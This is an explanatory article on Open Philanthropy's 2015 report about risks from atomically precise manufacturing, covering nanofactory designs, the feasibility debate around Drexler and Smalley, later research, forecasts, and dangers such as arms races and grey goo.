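# Open Philanthropy's 2015 investigation of risks from atomically precise manufacturing

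## What Open Philanthropy studied, and how

*Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* is a short report on whether a proposed manufacturing technology could one day cause a global catastrophe. Nick Beckstead, a research analyst, prepared it for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, and it appeared on June 5, 2015. Atomically precise manufacturing, or APM, would turn cheap chemicals into large objects with every atom in its designed place. Its best-known proponent is Eric Drexler, who set out the underlying ideas in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and *Nanosystems* (1992). Beckstead found no scientific consensus that APM is possible even in principle, and little agreement on how or when anyone might develop it. He concluded that APM, if achieved, would probably make weapons much easier to develop and mass-produce, but he recommended no grant and closed with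 ten questions for further research.

### The funder and its way of choosing causes

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017). The project was first called GiveWell Labs. *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)*, by co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2014), announced the new name on August 20, 2014, and explained that it was only a brand for the moment, since the staff still formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy did not become a separate organisation until June 2017. It announced its present name, Coefficient Giving, on November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Because of this history, the APM report is available on two websites, and some of the interview notes behind it carry GiveWell's name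 while others carry Open Philanthropy's.

Open Philanthropy picks causes before it picks grants. A cause is a field, such as pandemic preparedness, in which a grantmaker needs its own expertise and contacts to give well. The funder's *Cause Selection* sets out three tests. Importance depends on how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness, which the staff called crowdedness in 2014, depends on how much attention others already give the problem, especially other large philanthropists. A cause is tractable if a funder has clear ways to contribute to progress.

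A shallow investigation is the quick first look that informs these judgements. A staff member talks to a few experts, reads some background material and tries to establish what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. Karnofsky (2013), in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, planned on about 20 hours for each, compared with about three months for a deeper study. Some took much longer, including the one on climate change, and the published interviews on APM alone spanned five months. GiveWell's copy of the report, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, opens with a warning that staff usually work on such overviews for a fixed time and do not vet them to the standard of GiveWell's charity recommendations.

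APM entered this process as a possible global catastrophic risk. In *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, Alexander Berger defined such a risk as one bad enough to change humanity's very long-term course for the worse, anywhere from a dramatic slowdown in the rise of living standards to extinction. Writing in 2014, he expected these risks to score well on importance, and also on crowdedness, because insurers and governments seem to give little attention to disasters they think very unlikely. He expected low scores on tractability because a funder would struggle to know whether it had made any difference. By then the staff had published shallow investigations of asteroids, volcanic eruptions, nuclear weapons and several other threats, and still hoped to do one on nanotechnology. Open Philanthropy later said it looked into APM because some comprehensive treatments of global catastrophic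 risk discussed it, and because governments and philanthropists appeared to give it little attention.

### What counts as APM

Most of what scientists call nanotechnology is outside the report's scope. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal programme that coordinates research in the field, defines nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). This includes carbon nanotubes, strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes (DNA origami), and microscopes that can image single atoms. None of these lets anyone load a design into a machine and have it build a large object.

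Molecular nanotechnology is the older and looser idea described in *Engines of Creation*. Drexler imagined tiny mobile machines he called assemblers, which would bond atoms into chosen patterns and so "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". He has since said that he used a less conservative standard of proof in that book than in *Nanosystems* and considered more possibilities.

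APM, the narrower proposal that *Nanosystems* examines in detail, would use programmable, factory-style machinery to turn a short list of elements into objects large enough to hold. It is roughly what people used to call molecular manufacturing. Beckstead chose it because he knew of no argument that ordinary nanotechnology could cause a global catastrophe, but did know of such arguments about APM and molecular nanotechnology. Of those two, APM had the stronger evidence for its feasibility, according to Drexler himself. The distinction between APM and molecular nanotechnology matters for the dispute over feasibility because some well-known criticisms are aimed at assemblers and may not apply to APM.

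### How a nanofactory would work

The proposal centres on the nanofactory, a desktop-sized or larger box that would make products from data files, as a 3D printer does. Drexler outlined how it would work in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015). *Nanosystems* covers the physics and possible designs in more detail.

The process starts with small molecules made of common elements such as carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Nanoscale devices inside the factory each bind one of these molecules and use tiny motors and gearboxes to carry it to a chosen site on the piece under construction, where it reacts and bonds. This step is called mechanosynthesis. A nanofactory would control where each reaction happens and in what order, whereas in ordinary chemistry molecules meet by chance in solution. Larger devices then join the small blocks into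 bigger components, and others join those, until the product reaches everyday size.

Each device would have to specialise in a particular input to work efficiently, so a general-purpose factory would need many kinds of device. Drexler thinks such a factory could make everything modern industry makes and more. He also thinks people without industrial infrastructure could run one, using a chemical processor to extract the necessary elements from local materials and the air.

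Beckstead reproduced thirteen performance figures from *Nanosystems*. They include placing reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, roughly the width of a hydrogen atom; assembling a 1 kg object in under 10^4 seconds, or less than three hours; running computers at 10^16 instructions per second per watt; and making materials with a tensile strength above 5 × 10^10 pascals, well over ten times that of high-grade steel. The book originally printed the strength in gigapascals, which made it a billion times too high, and Drexler corrected the error in correspondence. Beckstead said he did not fully understand the significance, "or even the meaning", of many of these items.

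One more figure on the list has a bearing on catastrophe: production systems that could double their own stock of equipment in under 10^4 seconds. In the January interview Drexler gave a rough derivation of a still shorter time. Suppose the devices move molecular parts along at 10 centimetres per second, with the parts 1 nanometre apart. The number of parts passing any point is then

0.1 m/s ÷ 10^-9 m = 10^8 per second,

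so a device could perform about 100 million reactions a second. Real factories would need long chains of devices and heavier machinery to combine their output, so Drexler cut the rate a hundredfold, to 10^6 a second. At that speed, he estimated, a nanofactory could still make enough parts for another metre-scale nanofactory in about 1,000 seconds, or 17 minutes, given enough energy and cooling.

The notes give the result without a derivation, but simple arithmetic shows where a number of that size could come from. In 1,000 seconds, a device working at 10^6 operations a second performs 10^9 operations. A diamond cube 100 nanometres on a side, about the size Drexler has in mind for the larger devices, contains a little under 2 × 10^8 atoms. If each operation adds one atom, a device of that size adds five or six times as many atoms as it contains. The extra atoms have to cover the conveyors,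 the bigger assemblers and the casing, and there are fewer of them if each part must pass through many devices in turn.

The need for energy and cooling is a major constraint. Drexler suggests that the process might need five or ten times the thermodynamic minimum energy, which is on the same scale as smelting metal from ore. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014), Phoenix, co-founder of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, described a slower case, in which a factory that copied itself once a day could yield a billion factories in a month. Thirty doublings at 1,000 seconds each would take little more than eight hours, but no power supply could support that rate. In practice, energy, heat and feedstock would limit growth much more than the speed of the devices would.

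### Soft and hard pathways

Nobody can build a nanofactory today, and researchers disagree about where to start. Soft approaches use biological molecules, such as DNA, that assemble themselves into designed structures. Hard approaches place atoms directly, usually with scanning probe microscopy, which uses a very fine tip to image and move single atoms. IBM researchers once used this method to spell out the company's name in atoms.

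Drexler prefers to start with soft machines. The first would be a 3D printer made of self-assembled biomolecules and working in liquid. Tiny stepper motors, controlled by light signals from outside, would move its printing head along three axes in steps of about a nanometre. Without picking anything up, the head could, for instance, remove a protective chemical group from a chosen spot on a surface so that a building block drifting in the liquid would bind there. The printer would be too floppy to position small molecules because heat would keep its parts jiggling, but Drexler expects each generation to build a stiffer and more capable one. Designers would gradually replace the random motion of the liquid with mechanical transport, until the machinery could run dry. He says soft systems are difficult to design but fairly simple to make, and that hard systems are simple to design but cannot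 yet be made.

Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield, and Adam Marblestone, of MIT's Synthetic Neurobiology Group, also favoured the soft route as a place to start. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with probe microscopes, was more enthusiastic about the hard route. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014* (2014), he cited an experiment in which researchers swapped a tin atom on the microscope's tip for a silicon atom in a surface, but added that the vast majority of the work had only slid atoms and molecules across surfaces. He granted that self-assembly might be faster, since many assemblies can proceed at once. Beckstead took no side, writing that he had not closely investigated either pathway.

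### How Beckstead gathered his evidence

The investigation consisted mainly of conversations with Phoenix, Marblestone, Moriarty, Jones and Drexler. Drexler gave two interviews on the record, in October 2014 and January 2015, and the others gave one each. Beckstead also talked informally with Drexler, read documents Drexler supplied, and listened to audiobooks of *Nano* by Ed Regis, *The Visioneers* by Patrick McCray and Drexler's *Radical Abundance*. Some of what Beckstead learned is not in the public notes. Four of the report's 56 footnotes cite only undocumented conversations, and two of those four support claims about weapons.

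This group is small and not independent. Phoenix had written with Drexler, and Marblestone was a scientific adviser to the funder. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the report focuses substantially on Drexler's perspective, explaining that very few people had worked on APM and that he had done a large share of the existing work. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Beckstead had worked with Drexler at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the notes of the 2014 interviews still list Beckstead as a research fellow there.

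A more balanced reading list would have been hard to assemble because, according to Moriarty, few nanoscientists knew Drexler's work well and nobody had formally published a comprehensive summary of the criticisms. The most detailed objections were on Jones's blog, *Soft Machines*, and included a debate of about 50 pages between Moriarty and Phoenix.

Beckstead reported what his interviewees and a few scientific bodies thought about the technical arguments. He did not try to settle those arguments himself, which he judged would take substantial additional work. The report is therefore a fair guide to who believed what in 2014, but it adds almost nothing of its own on whether a nanofactory would work.

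### Who else was working on it

Beckstead used funding figures to assess how crowded the field was. The Foresight Institute, the largest of the small non-profits he found promoting APM or molecular nanotechnology, had revenue of $814,135 in 2013, though GiveWell was unsure how much of its work concerned APM. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing had $2,194, and he could find no figures for Phoenix's centre. The 2015 US federal budget gave the National Nanotechnology Initiative more than $1.5 billion, but none of it went to a focused effort on APM. Phoenix guessed that the world spent about $1 million a year on APM, excluding any secret project.

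Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Adam Marblestone on August 27, 2014* (2014) is the source for the claim that there was no focused effort. Marblestone stressed that he was no historian of the field, but he believed that the early vision of molecular manufacturing had helped inspire the federal initiative, which then turned to safer, incremental work on materials and nanoparticles amid public alarm about "nano-bots" and runaway replicators.

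How neglected APM looks depends on which spending one counts. Nobody was funding a nanofactory, but a lot of money had gone into techniques that building one might require. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014), Jones put past investment in scanning tunnelling microscopy alone, a central tool of the hard pathway, at around £1 billion. He thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is difficult. Drexler blamed misconceptions and a lack of direction. *A conversation with Eric Drexler on October 8th, 2014* (Beckstead 2014) records his complaint that research projects pursued shorter-term goals and that few people were coordinating work towards APM. If Drexler is right, a modest sum spent on coordination might achieve a lot, but on Jones's view the small budgets are a much weaker guide to what a new funder could achieve.

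Beckstead found that APM received little attention, but he drew only a weak conclusion from this. He wrote that APM did not yet pose a significant risk and that nobody could know how much attention it would attract as it matured. Official interest did increase slightly, and by September 2016 the US Department of Energy had paid for all or part of two workshops on APM, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Adam Marblestone and Dr. Eric Drexler* (2016). In a later profile, *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours still found little effort to shape the technology, and considered the low investment in building it a reason for less urgency.

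## Whether atomically precise manufacturing is possible, and how soon

None of the five people Open Philanthropy interviewed argued that APM would violate the laws of physics. They disagreed about what a nanofactory could make, how engineers might develop one, and why progress had been so slow. The best-known public dispute over feasibility was mostly about a different question, whether a machine could pick up and place atoms one at a time.

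### Drexler's case

Cells are full of molecular machines. A ribosome, for example, builds proteins by joining amino acids in a specified order, and does so reliably even though heat keeps the molecules around it in violent motion. Drexler takes this as evidence that molecular-sized machines can make precise products, including more machines. Jones and Marblestone both partly accepted the argument, though Marblestone told Open Philanthropy that what biological machines can do is only roughly analogous to what the proposed machines would do.

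Drexler then departs from biology by proposing that a nanofactory carry each reactant to its site. Most unwanted encounters would never happen, so chemists would not have to rely on differences in reactivity to get the product they want. A device could also hold two reactants in the best alignment while their vibrations knocked them together more than a trillion times a second. Drexler concludes from the standard theory of reaction rates that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. He proposes handling breakdowns and remaining errors with spare capacity, as in any factory.

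He also complains that critics attack a machine he never proposed. *Engines of Creation* has a section headed "universal assembler", but the book also says that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist", and APM involves no such device. That defence is fair for APM, but the book's sweeping promises gave readers some excuse for taking the idea broadly.

### The dispute with Smalley

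Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms, and was a leading advocate of a national nanotechnology programme. His September 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, appeared under a line that gave "never" as the answer to how soon Drexler's tiny robots would arrive.

Smalley had two objections. An assembler that places single atoms needs several manipulators about as small as the atoms themselves, and there is no room for them all (the "fat fingers" problem). The atom must also bond to the manipulator and then detach at the right moment, but it may stay stuck (the "sticky fingers" problem).

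Drexler answered in 2003 with an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he then chaired. He wrote that his assemblers would position whole reactive molecules, not loose atoms, and that "like enzymes and ribosomes" they did not need fingers. The trade magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with three other letters (Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*).

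Smalley began his reply by crediting *Engines of Creation* with starting his own work on nanotechnology. He took it as agreed that fingers would not work, and added that they would do even worse with molecules, which have more atoms to control. If the assembler instead used something like an enzyme, it could do precise chemistry, but enzymes work in water, and Smalley pointed out that biology cannot make a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. If it worked without water, it would need a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries, and he asked Drexler to explain it.

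Drexler's second letter described a factory without enzymes or living cells. He argued that the atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during a reaction, so nothing has to hold each one separately. If a reaction gives the wrong product, the designer can change the conditions or choose a different product. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes without enzymes, and mechanical positioning would extend what they can do. He ended by asking for an independent scientific review.

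The magazine gave Smalley the last word. He granted that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one, because the reactants have to follow a particular path through a "many-dimensional hyperspace" of possible arrangements. Only something very like an enzyme, working in a liquid, could guide them, he said. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

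### Which of Smalley's objections survive

Jones expected APM to be much harder than its supporters thought, but he did not think Smalley had won the argument against it. In Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* (MNT is molecular nanotechnology), he argued that the hyperspace objection would also rule out ordinary chemistry, since molecules in a heated flask usually form the expected products without anything guiding them. He compared the energies of the possible arrangements to a landscape, with the reactants in one deep valley, the products in another, and a mountain pass between them. Molecules almost always take the pass because the surrounding slopes are too steep. Fixing one reactant to a surface and holding the other in place leaves fewer ways for the reaction to go wrong.

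Jones also discussed an experiment in which Saw-Wai Hla and colleagues used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to prepare reactants from two iodobenzene molecules, push them together and join them into one molecule of biphenyl. He suspected that Smalley's argument would have ruled out this sort of reaction. However, he noted that the team worked at 20 kelvin (about −253 °C), presumably to keep the molecules still, and had to inject and withdraw electrons through the tip because pushing alone was not enough.

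Moriarty said more bluntly that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", although he thought some of Smalley's other criticisms were important. He was speaking in a 2011 interview excerpted in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. The claim about water was also too strong. The protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment, according to the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006).

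The objection about the short list still holds. Drexler's advice to choose another reaction or another product is sound chemistry, but someone has to find reactions that work for each material. Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, called the central idea of computer-controlled chemistry on single molecules "demonstrably valid", but wrote that *Nanosystems* lacked the "low-level machine language", meaning the detailed chemistry for each material that the assembly routines would need. At that time nobody had carried out even the simplest reaction in the book, pulling a single hydrogen atom off a surface by mechanical force. The argument for a nanofactory therefore depends on a large body of chemistry that nobody has worked out, though this does not show that a nanofactory is impossible.

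### Two official reviews

*Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), a report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, dismissed molecular manufacturing. It discussed the subject on only two pages, both of which Open Philanthropy quoted in its notes. The academies had found nothing in peer-reviewed journals to suggest that the necessary machines were possible, and reported that most scientists thought a self-replicating mechanical nanorobot impossible. They repeated Smalley's two objections. They also cited the Harvard chemist George Whitesides, who questioned how an assembler would manage the large amounts of energy that go in and out as bonds form, and noted that surrounding atoms would constantly jostle such a small machine.

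The criticisms addressed a free-standing assembler that gathers atoms from its environment and copies itself, so Open Philanthropy thought it unclear whether they applied to APM. The finger objections probably don't apply to a system that handles molecules instead of single atoms. Jostling by gas or liquid would probably matter much less to machinery fixed in a vacuum, though the machinery would still shake with its own heat. The energy problem applies more directly, since a nanofactory would also have to power an enormous number of reactions and remove the heat.

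The American review was more favorable to the idea. Congress had asked the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, whether molecular self-assembly was a feasible way to manufacture materials and devices. After a workshop in February 2005, the council's committee concluded that it was feasible for materials and fairly simple devices. On its own initiative, the committee then considered the harder question of systems that could build complex products with molecular precision.

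Its discussion of errors helps to explain why the question is hard. Simple self-assembly has no way to correct mistakes, so the chance of a defect grows with the number of parts. If each of *n* steps fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of a perfect product is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*np*).

The 100-nanometre diamond cube described earlier has nearly 2 × 10^8 atoms. At one mistake per million placements, almost 200 of them would be misplaced. To get a perfect cube half the time, a machine that placed atoms one at a time could make only one mistake in roughly 300 million placements. A working device need not be perfect, and the committee noted that real factories and living cells limit the damage from errors by sorting, purifying and restricting how parts can move. But a nanofactory would have to combine very low error rates with very high speed and, in the committee's judgement,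 near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency.

The committee identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but held that the speeds, error rates and efficiencies such systems might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", because nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas. Calculations could show that a structure would be stable but not how to build it, and the tools needed to build it did not exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel and to studies of space elevators. This comparison leaves open whether Drexler was early or wrong. The committee recommended funding researchers who could produce experiments linked to the theoretical models.

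Drexler described this review in his October 2014 interview with Beckstead. He said that Washington's nanotechnology leaders had been hostile and had pressed first for no study, then for a negative one. He also said that the committee had found no fundamental problem with his analysis, but that its recommendation to fund experiments disappeared from the executive summary and attracted little notice. His summary of the technical finding is accurate, but the committee had said it could not properly evaluate the ideas without experiments, so its failure to find an error is weak evidence that there is none.

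### How many materials

Moriarty thought APM was probably feasible in principle for "a relatively narrow subset of materials". He told GiveWell that silicon looked more promising than the diamond-like materials Drexler's followers favour, because researchers can more easily prepare large, flat silicon surfaces with few defects. Open Philanthropy was unsure how much he and Drexler really disagreed, since Drexler also works with a limited set of materials. But Drexler expects those materials to be enough to make everything modern industry makes and more, while Moriarty considered claims that assemblers could make "virtually anything" fundamentally flawed.

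Moriarty's preference for silicon fits the experimental record. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered a silicon surface with a single layer of hydrogen and used current from a microscope tip to remove chosen atoms. An Australian team later used the resulting gaps to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) reports that by 2024 researchers had made wires and logic gates on such surfaces and were using related methods to prototype parts for quantum computers. This is real progress on the hard pathway, but it is weak evidence about other materials, and removing hydrogen with an electric current falls far short of building a solid object by moving molecules into place.

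### From soft machines to hard ones

Jones and Drexler both liked the soft pathway, but Jones doubted that it led to a nanofactory. The machines in cells are floppy and wet, they assemble themselves, and some of their motors run on random thermal motion. The gears and bearings in *Nanosystems* are rigid and have to resist that motion. Jones told GiveWell that nobody had a clear idea how to get from soft machines to rigid ones, though he could not rule it out on technical grounds. He also worried about the strong forces between surfaces at this scale. In 2008 he wrote that the economic importance of rigid nanomachines would be "virtually nil" if they ran only in a vacuum at low temperature.

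DNA nanotechnology has advanced a good deal on the soft side of this gap. Shvydun and colleagues describe boxes, gears and rotors made of folded DNA, and a single small batch can contain 10^12 copies of a design. A typical flat structure has an area of 8,000 to 10,000 square nanometres and about 200 sites where chemists can attach a chosen molecule or piece of metal. The sites are therefore about 6 or 7 nanometres apart, a spacing about sixty times as large as the positioning precision in *Nanosystems*.

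Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, now funds work that bears on Jones's doubt. Its £50 million *Universal Fabricators* programme supports 11 teams that will try to use proteins to assemble hard, inorganic materials for optical fibres, filtering membranes and magnets. Researchers can now use AI to predict how a single protein will fold and to design new ones. But nobody can yet direct trillions of proteins to organise themselves into something large enough to hold, a challenge ARIA calls the "Protein Assembly Problem".

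If the teams succeed, they will have shown that soft molecules can shape some of the hard materials Smalley thought biology could not make, but they will not have built hard machines. In many of the intended products, the protein is only a template that is burned off or washed away once the mineral has formed. ARIA's *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals* (2026) also sets targets that are modest by Drexler's standards. The minimum is 10-nanometre precision across a centimetre-sized structure, and an output of more than a gram, or 10 metres of fibre, a month. The call excludes projects that rely mainly on DNA or RNA as the scaffold.

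ARIA does not describe the programme as a step towards a nanofactory. The programme's director, Ivan Jayapurna, mentioned atomically precise manufacturing in *Universal Fabricator*, an early draft of the programme's rationale, but set it aside. He thought a "practically universal" range of useful products was possible without the ability to make every stable arrangement of atoms, and he aimed for materials that were statistically robust rather than atomically perfect.

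### Hard science or too little effort

If Drexler is right that misconceptions and poor coordination held APM back, the slow progress before 2015 is weak evidence of how difficult APM is. Jones, who mainly blamed the science itself, told GiveWell about Don Eigler, whose work moving atoms with a probe microscope attracted investors. The advances they hoped for did not come, and the funding ended. But Jones acknowledged that competition and specialisation in American science tend to discourage grand visions, and that investors want returns too soon.

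Some evidence supports Drexler. In 2005 Moriarty, who was sceptical of the grander claims, wrote that a programme to develop basic mechanosynthesis would be a "laudable and exciting goal" and that no such programme existed. Jones had set a list of technical challenges for Drexler's supporters. He was asked about them later in the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* He knew of some progress on three of them through a design program from the company Nanorex, which seemed to have stopped around 2008, and of none on two others. ARIA's explanation for the neglect of protein assembly is close to Drexler's complaint: the work falls between academic biology and industrial manufacturing, so neither funds it properly.

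The two explanations are compatible. Funders spent heavily on research into probe microscopes and DNA, and Jones is right that this work exposed real difficulties. But they spent very little on the reactions a nanofactory would need, so nobody knows how quickly a determined effort would progress. Public money still goes mainly to nearer-term goals. In September 2026 the University of Manchester's *£12.6 million programme to unlock the next generation of photonics* (2026) announced government funding for atomic-scale engineering of materials for use in secure communications, sensors and quantum computers.

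### The forecasts

Drexler told Beckstead in 2014 that, given agreement on a pathway and a well-funded, well-run programme, it would be "hard to rule out" APM within ten years of the programme's start. Phoenix thought a secret government project might take as little as ten years. Neither forecast has been proved wrong, because both depended on a programme and there is no public sign of one. In August 2024, Shvydun and colleagues found that APM was still at an early stage, that its applications were scattered across specialised fields, and that the difficulty of scaling from microscopic to everyday sizes was holding up progress.

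The ten-year figure was not new, however. By 2004 Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology was calling a working fabricator plausible "within a decade", and a year later Moriarty mentioned claims that a crash programme could deliver a molecular manufacturing system in under ten years. Drexler said in 2014 that potential development times had kept shrinking as other fields advanced, but his side's public estimates had hardly changed.

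In August 2014, Marblestone thought it "extremely unlikely" that dangers from molecular manufacturing, such as international instability, would arise within ten years, and they did not. This does not count against APM's feasibility, because his forecast was about dangers, and it was easy to get right if nobody was trying to build a nanofactory.

Moriarty estimated optimistically that building small three-dimensional objects atom by atom with a probe microscope, a method that could not be scaled up, would take 30 years, or until about 2044. He thought advanced APM extremely unlikely before then. The National Research Council's committee had reached a similar date by extrapolating from chipmaking. Chipmakers were working at 90 nanometres in 2006, and if they kept halving that every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years. The committee warned that many unpredictable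 factors could upset the trend.

All these forecasts were made before AI systems could predict protein structures, an advance ARIA dates to 2020. The slow progress of the decade after 2014 may therefore be a poor guide to the next decade, at least on the soft pathway. A nanofactory still seems some way off, since ARIA said in 2026 that no current manufacturing process combined molecular precision with reliable industrial-scale production.

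Most of the interviewees thought a careful observer would notice progress towards atomically precise manufacturing. Drexler expected visible advances in the stiffness of nanoscale structures and in the number of moving parts well before the technology matured. Phoenix thought a secret project might give no warning, since a government could hire competent but little-known scientists and prepare its designs in advance. Marblestone doubted that such a project could hide its purchases of chemicals or its researchers' absence, and he thought secrecy would slow it down. He pointed out that DNA origami was a chance discovery that a centralised programme might never have made.

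## The dangers, and what a funder could do about them

### Cheap weapons

Beckstead worried most about weapons. A nanofactory could make them from common materials and also make more nanofactories, so a country or group could start with very little equipment. Engineers could print and test parts on the spot, which would shorten the time between a design and a working weapon. Open Philanthropy guessed that the most worrying products would include new kinds of drones and easily made centrifuges for enriching uranium. It added that terrorist groups might be able to mass-produce weapons cheaply.

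Chris Phoenix made the fullest argument about states, telling GiveWell that exponential growth in weapons production worried him most. The daily doubling that would turn one factory into a billion in a month (2^30, or about 1.07 billion) would also make a small lead very valuable. If two countries' factories double daily and one country starts ten days earlier, it has 2^10, or about 1,000, times as many factories for as long as both keep doubling. Shortages of energy and raw materials would eventually stop the doubling and let the rival catch up, but the leader might use its advantage before then.

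Phoenix thought such a lead could give one country a decisive military advantage, and that fear of it could itself be dangerous. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side knowing roughly how the other could retaliate. Nanofactories would make this hard to judge by producing a varied and fast-changing mix of weapons and defences, and Phoenix expected attackers to have a large advantage over defenders. A government that saw a rival getting close might therefore strike first, wreck the rival's technological base or force it to accept very intrusive surveillance, even before anyone had made a weapon with APM.

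Richard Jones doubted that nanofactories would produce large quantities of cheap weapons, even if someone built them. He told GiveWell that the price of their products would have to cover development as well as materials, as the price of a transistor does. This is a good reply to the idea that anyone could have an arsenal for the price of the feedstock, since a new weapon still needs designers and tests. It is less persuasive about an arms race between states, because a government that has already paid for development does not have to recover the money on each weapon. Transistors are also an awkward example, since their makers spread enormous development costs over so many units that each one costs almost nothing.

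Jones also found other weapons more frightening. He expected robot weapons, which his Sheffield colleague Noel Sharkey studied, to become a threat well before anything made with APM, and thought non-state groups might be able to afford them within ten years. That is a reason to work on robot weapons first. The later danger from APM would remain, although nanofactories would change less in a world that already had cheap robot weapons.

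Adam Marblestone agreed with Phoenix that instability could follow if one country developed the technology well before others, but he told Open Philanthropy that this was not a major near-term threat. Researchers were publishing the underlying science openly, he said, which would make it hard for any country to get far ahead. Drexler argued that APM could ease some of the pressures behind future wars by making energy and other resources abundant, so governments preparing to fight over them would be planning for obsolete conflicts. But that abundance would arrive only once nanofactories were in wide use, and Phoenix was worried about the race to get them before then.

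Phoenix himself hoped the threats might never materialise. He pointed out that many of the dangerous uses of biotechnology had not been pursued, and that petrol might once have sounded frightening but had not become a major threat as an incendiary. Beckstead's report gives reasons to take the danger seriously but doesn't estimate the probability of an arms race or a war.

### Grey goo

Grey goo is the more famous danger, but the people Beckstead interviewed took it less seriously. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He reasoned that machines with better parts could outcompete living things, just as early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube computers.

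Drexler and Phoenix still thought runaway replicators, or "grey goo", were physically possible when Beckstead wrote his report, but both ranked them below weapons. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo had nothing to do with the factory-style machinery of APM. A nanofactory would stay in one place and depend on people for feedstock and power. Someone would have to design grey goo deliberately.

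Phoenix listed what the designer would need: a miniature mobile nanofactory, an equally small and mobile processor for raw materials, a computer to control each machine, a way to harvest materials from the surroundings, and machines too small to clean up easily. This work would serve no practical purpose, whereas armies have an obvious use for better weapons. Anyone who could do it could probably make dangerous weapons by simpler means first. Phoenix still thought someone would probably try eventually.

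Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering wrote in 2004 that Drexler had retracted his concerns about grey goo. But according to Open Philanthropy, he ruled out only that it could arise by accident, not that someone could design it deliberately.

Jones had a more basic doubt. A replicator would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is, and he wrote in *Soft Machines* (2004) that he would be "very surprised" if engineers could improve on evolution. He was evidently not very worried about grey goo. When GiveWell asked what he would do with £100 million, one of his ideas was making something like artificial bacteria, which the interview notes describe as "in some ways similar to grey goo". Marblestone thought grey goo was at least decades away because it would require both self-replication and the ability to feed on ordinary, impure materials, and nobody would ever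 have to develop either.

Open Philanthropy remained highly uncertain whether grey goo was possible, how hard it would be to make, how much APM would help, and whether anyone would want to make it. The low ranking is therefore mostly a judgement about likelihood and timing, as nobody argued that grey goo would be a smaller disaster than a war.

### How much warning there would be

A funder can wait if the danger will be visible in time to act. The possibility of a secret state programme, which Phoenix raised, was the main reason to think it might not be. Marblestone thought such a programme unlikely because no government was known to consider molecular manufacturing a priority. The technology was too uncertain, and too far from solving any urgent problem, to suit the way the US government funded research. Drexler told Beckstead that a secret project would be "implausible in the present climate".

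Apart from Marblestone's point that missing chemicals and researchers would attract attention, these replies depend on governments' lack of interest, which could change. A convincing demonstration, or a scientific consensus that nanofactories are feasible, would give governments a reason to start secret programmes. A funder who relied on published research would then be unable to follow the field just as it became dangerous.

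Even without secrecy, a warning helps only if it leaves enough time to act. Suppose it takes five years to build up a group of competent policy researchers. A funder who waits for clear signs of progress loses little if they come ten years before the danger, but starts too late if they come three years before. None of the interviewees estimated how far ahead of the danger such signs would come, and Beckstead included this among his open questions.

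Marblestone did suggest signs to look for. One was nanoscale manufacturing in three dimensions, which would be a major advance on the two-dimensional work chipmakers already did. Others were cheaper and more varied raw materials than DNA, and objects larger than a few tens of nanometres made with the same precision. He thought any attempt to use impure feedstocks would deserve especially close attention.

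Phoenix wanted to make secrecy less likely by encouraging hobbyists and academics to develop the technology in the open. He thought progress would then be gradual, the military would not be in charge, and no country would be likely to get far ahead. This reversed his earlier view. He thought such a community, given a good first project, had a reasonable chance of building objects of about a cubic micron within five years, though not a nanofactory. But open development would also help the small groups that Beckstead feared might mass-produce weapons.

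### Four things a funder could do

Beckstead listed four options: help scientists reach a consensus on feasibility, pay for policy research, pay for development, or monitor progress.

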